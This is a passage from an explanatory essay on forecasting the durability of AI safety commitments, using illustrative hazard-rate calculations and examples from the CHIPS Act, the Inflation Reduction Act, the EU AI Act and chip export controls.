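Suppose the technology is also unusually prone to shocks. Each year there is a 20% chance of a competitiveness shock that raises the ordinary hazard to 25%, and a 10% chance of an accident that cuts it to 1%. The ordinary hazard then averages 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.1 × 1%, or 8.6%. Even if a new party's 50% stays the same, the commitment's chance of surviving falls from 65% to 59%. In this example the election matters much more than the shocks.

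Whether people will still follow the order needs a separate estimate. If agencies and companies still follow 60% of the orders that remain in force, the chance that this one is both in force and followed is 0.65 × 0.60, or about 39%. The 60% has to be the compliance rate among orders still in force, which may be low because some orders last only because everyone ignores them.

A forecaster can check from outside whether a commitment has substance by counting enforcement authorities, inspectors, published audits and fines, long before any repeal. In June 2026, two years after the European Union's AI Act became law, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to enforce it, according to Forkast.

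### Changing the inputs

| Change to the example | In force at the end of 2029 | In force and followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 39% |
| Ordinary hazard of 2% instead of 5% | 71% | 43% |
| Ordinary hazard of 10% | 57% | 34% |
| Other party has a 70% chance of taking office | 57% | 34% |
| Other party, if it wins, has an 80% chance of revoking the order | 52% | 31% |
| Other party, if it wins, has a 20% chance of revoking it | 79% | 47% |
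| People follow 90% of surviving orders | 65% | 59% |
| People follow 30% of surviving orders | 65% | 20% |

The share of orders that people follow affects the forecast most and has the least evidence of any input. Finding out whether a policy is working would improve the forecast more than a better estimate of the yearly hazard would.

The same calculation works for other instruments. These inputs are illustrative too, and each row keeps the even odds of a change of party.

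| Instrument | Ordinary yearly hazard | 2029 hazard if the other party takes office | In force at the end of 2029 | Share of survivors followed | In force and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 5% | 50% | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| Statute already in effect | 1% | 5% | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Statute whose duties start in 2029 | 10% until the start, then 1% | 5% | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Voluntary accord | 15% | 30% | 56% | 40% | 22% |

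The third row allows for an early repeal like Colorado's. The accord's hazard is lower than the order's when the presidency changes party, because a new president can't cancel the companies' own promises, but higher in every other year.

A statute that has passed does almost twice as well as an order. If seeking a statute meant giving up the order, the statute would need about an even chance of passing to be the better choice (39 ÷ 76 is 51%). Even odds seem optimistic, since Congress has passed no general AI safety law. But a president can usually sign an order while Congress debates a statute, so seeking one rarely means giving up the other.

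None of these results is precise enough to report to two significant figures. A forecaster who calculates 39% should report "about 40%" and give the range that reasonable inputs produce.

### Features that might make a commitment last

#### Statutes and the votes behind them

Some statutes are safer from reversal than others. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and later used the same procedure to cut it back. The CHIPS Act went through the ordinary process with votes from both parties.

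A safety duty has some protection from repeal through budget reconciliation that a tax credit lacks. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits provisions in reconciliation bills that are extraneous to the budget (Good Judgment Open, *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation*, 2025). A plain repeal of a testing requirement would probably break that rule and so need 60 votes. The protection isn't complete, since supporters of the 2025 ban on state AI laws tried to get around the rule by tying the ban to broadband money.

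#### Money

Funding does most to make a commitment last once the government has spent it. By the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion for chip factories, and there is a strong case for finishing a half-built factory. Until the money is spent, an appropriation guarantees little, as the cancelled research awards show.

Governments can also drop the conditions on funding without ending the funding. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took a stake in Intel and, in exchange, removed the milestones that the company had not yet reached. GAO found that Intel's projects will now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. A government could likewise keep paying a laboratory's safety grant after dropping the tests that the laboratory was supposed to run.

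#### Groups that benefit

The clean-energy credits were partly a bet that subsidies would create their own defenders. The cuts to them were very uneven, so Muresianu goes too far in writing that reality has "mugged" this theory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) points out that nuclear and geothermal companies kept many of their incentives. Congress also extended the clean-fuel credit, which helps farmers who grow crops for fuel.

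Having allies in the governing party seems to have mattered more than the number of beneficiaries. Nearly 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, at an average of $6,709 each, according to a companion briefing by the Congressional Research Service. But people who have already bought a car lose nothing when the credit ends, and future buyers don't yet know they will buy one, whereas a nuclear operator collects its credit every year and would lose that income if the credit ended.

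In AI safety, the closest equivalent to a nuclear operator is a firm that audits models every year. Audit firms would defend a legal duty to hire them, but they might not defend a strict one, because their clients choose and pay them. Developers that have already built expensive safeguards could be better allies, since they gain if their rivals have to do the same.

#### Trade measures

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade measures by reserving advanced chips or access to large markets for countries that accept its safety rules.

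American chip controls show the risk of leaving such a measure to one government. The US government changed its position on chip sales to China four times in about twenty months, and for part of that time it collected a tariff on them. The November 2026 rule gives the Commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). An official who can grant exceptions can also trade them for something else. A treaty that listed the conditions and required other members to agree to any exception would be harder to bargain away, but also much harder to negotiate.

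#### Automatic triggers

A trigger changes a rule without a new vote when a measurement crosses a set threshold, but Congress can delete a trigger as easily as any other clause. The Inflation Reduction Act's main electricity credits were to phase out according to how far power plant emissions fell. For the technologies that kept the credits, a 2025 law replaced that trigger with a phase-out starting in 2033 regardless of emissions.

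Triggers can also be used to delay a rule. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) describes the European Commission's plan to start the AI Act's high-risk duties when standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Without that deadline, anyone who could slow down the standards could have delayed the duties indefinitely.

A trigger is therefore most useful when opponents can't influence the measurement and the stricter rule applies if no measurement is made. For example, a law might require the strictest tests for every new model unless an independent laboratory has shown that the model falls below a danger threshold.

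#### Sunset clauses

A law usually stays in force if Congress does nothing, but an expiry date means that inaction ends it. Suppose the statute already in effect, which has a 95% chance of lasting through 2029, were set to expire in 2028 unless Congress renewed it. If renewal had a 60% chance, the statute's chance of lasting through 2029 would fall to 57%.

Supporters with a lot at stake can lobby to renew a policy before it expires. The tax credit for chip factories covers only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* that letting the credit expire "will be a disaster for manufacturers". The people an AI safety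 commitment would protect from an accident have no trade group to lobby for its renewal.

Congress renews its ban on funding embryo destruction by including it in a bill that has to pass. It could keep an AI safety rule in force the same way, by renewing it in the annual defence bill.

### The case against locking in early rules

All these features would protect a bad rule as well as a good one. Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that a mistake could last for generations. An early AI rule may measure the wrong thing, or be so burdensome that only the largest developers can comply. Its drafters can't know whether it has either flaw, because they are regulating systems that do not exist yet.

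The option to repeal a rule can raise its expected value. Suppose a new rule has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, and everyone will know which after two years. If the government locks the rule in for ten years, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20 units. If it can repeal the rule after two years and does so only if the rule is harmful, the expected benefit over the same ten years is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20, or 52 units.

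Governments also repeal good rules. If a good rule has a 50% chance of being repealed for political reasons after two years, the flexible version is worth 28, still more than the locked-in version. The two are worth the same when that chance is two-thirds. Above that, locking in is better, even though it sometimes preserves a mistake.

The example leaves out the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe. If the rule might prevent one, its benefits far outweigh its harms, and the case for making it durable is stronger. But a durable rule that only looks protective would be especially dangerous here, because governments might stop looking for a better one.

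A government can make some parts of a commitment more durable than others. It could put the duties that are likely to stay useful in a statute, such as reporting incidents and giving inspectors access to models, and let an agency revise the tests and thresholds. The American rule on chemical accidents has ended up working roughly this way, with a stable core and disputed additions.

### When the technology moves quickly

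Using a yearly hazard means assuming that each year brings roughly the same amount of news. For AI, counting major model releases may be more natural, since each one gives somebody a new argument for changing the rules. If each release carries a 2% risk of reversal, three releases a year give a yearly hazard of about 6%, and eight give about 15%.

Faster AI progress should raise the risk of reversal most for orders, guidance and pledges, which one person or company can change in a day. Anthropic, for example, revised its safety policy in 2026 faster than any legislature could have acted. Faster progress would not speed up reversals that depend on a presidential election, which still comes every four years, or on an appeals court, which still takes about two years to annul a rule.

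Surprises don't all push policy in the same direction, as the reactions to Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview showed. Rapid progress makes any given document less likely to last, but it could make some kind of oversight more likely. This is another reason to forecast whether a requirement will last, rather than whether the document containing it will.

Rules can also go out of date without anyone reversing them, as thresholds based on computing power do. Of the AI rules still in force, a forecaster might estimate that 80% still serve their purpose after one year and 40% after three, whereas a constant share would be reasonable for an older technology. Long delays before a rule takes effect are also a bigger problem for AI, because a duty that begins three years after a law passes may apply to systems legislators never considered.

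Past reversal rates become a weaker guide the further ahead one looks, particularly if AI begins to change how companies and governments work. A twelve-month forecast for an AI commitment, revised after every major release, election or court ruling, will usually be more useful than a single figure for 2035.
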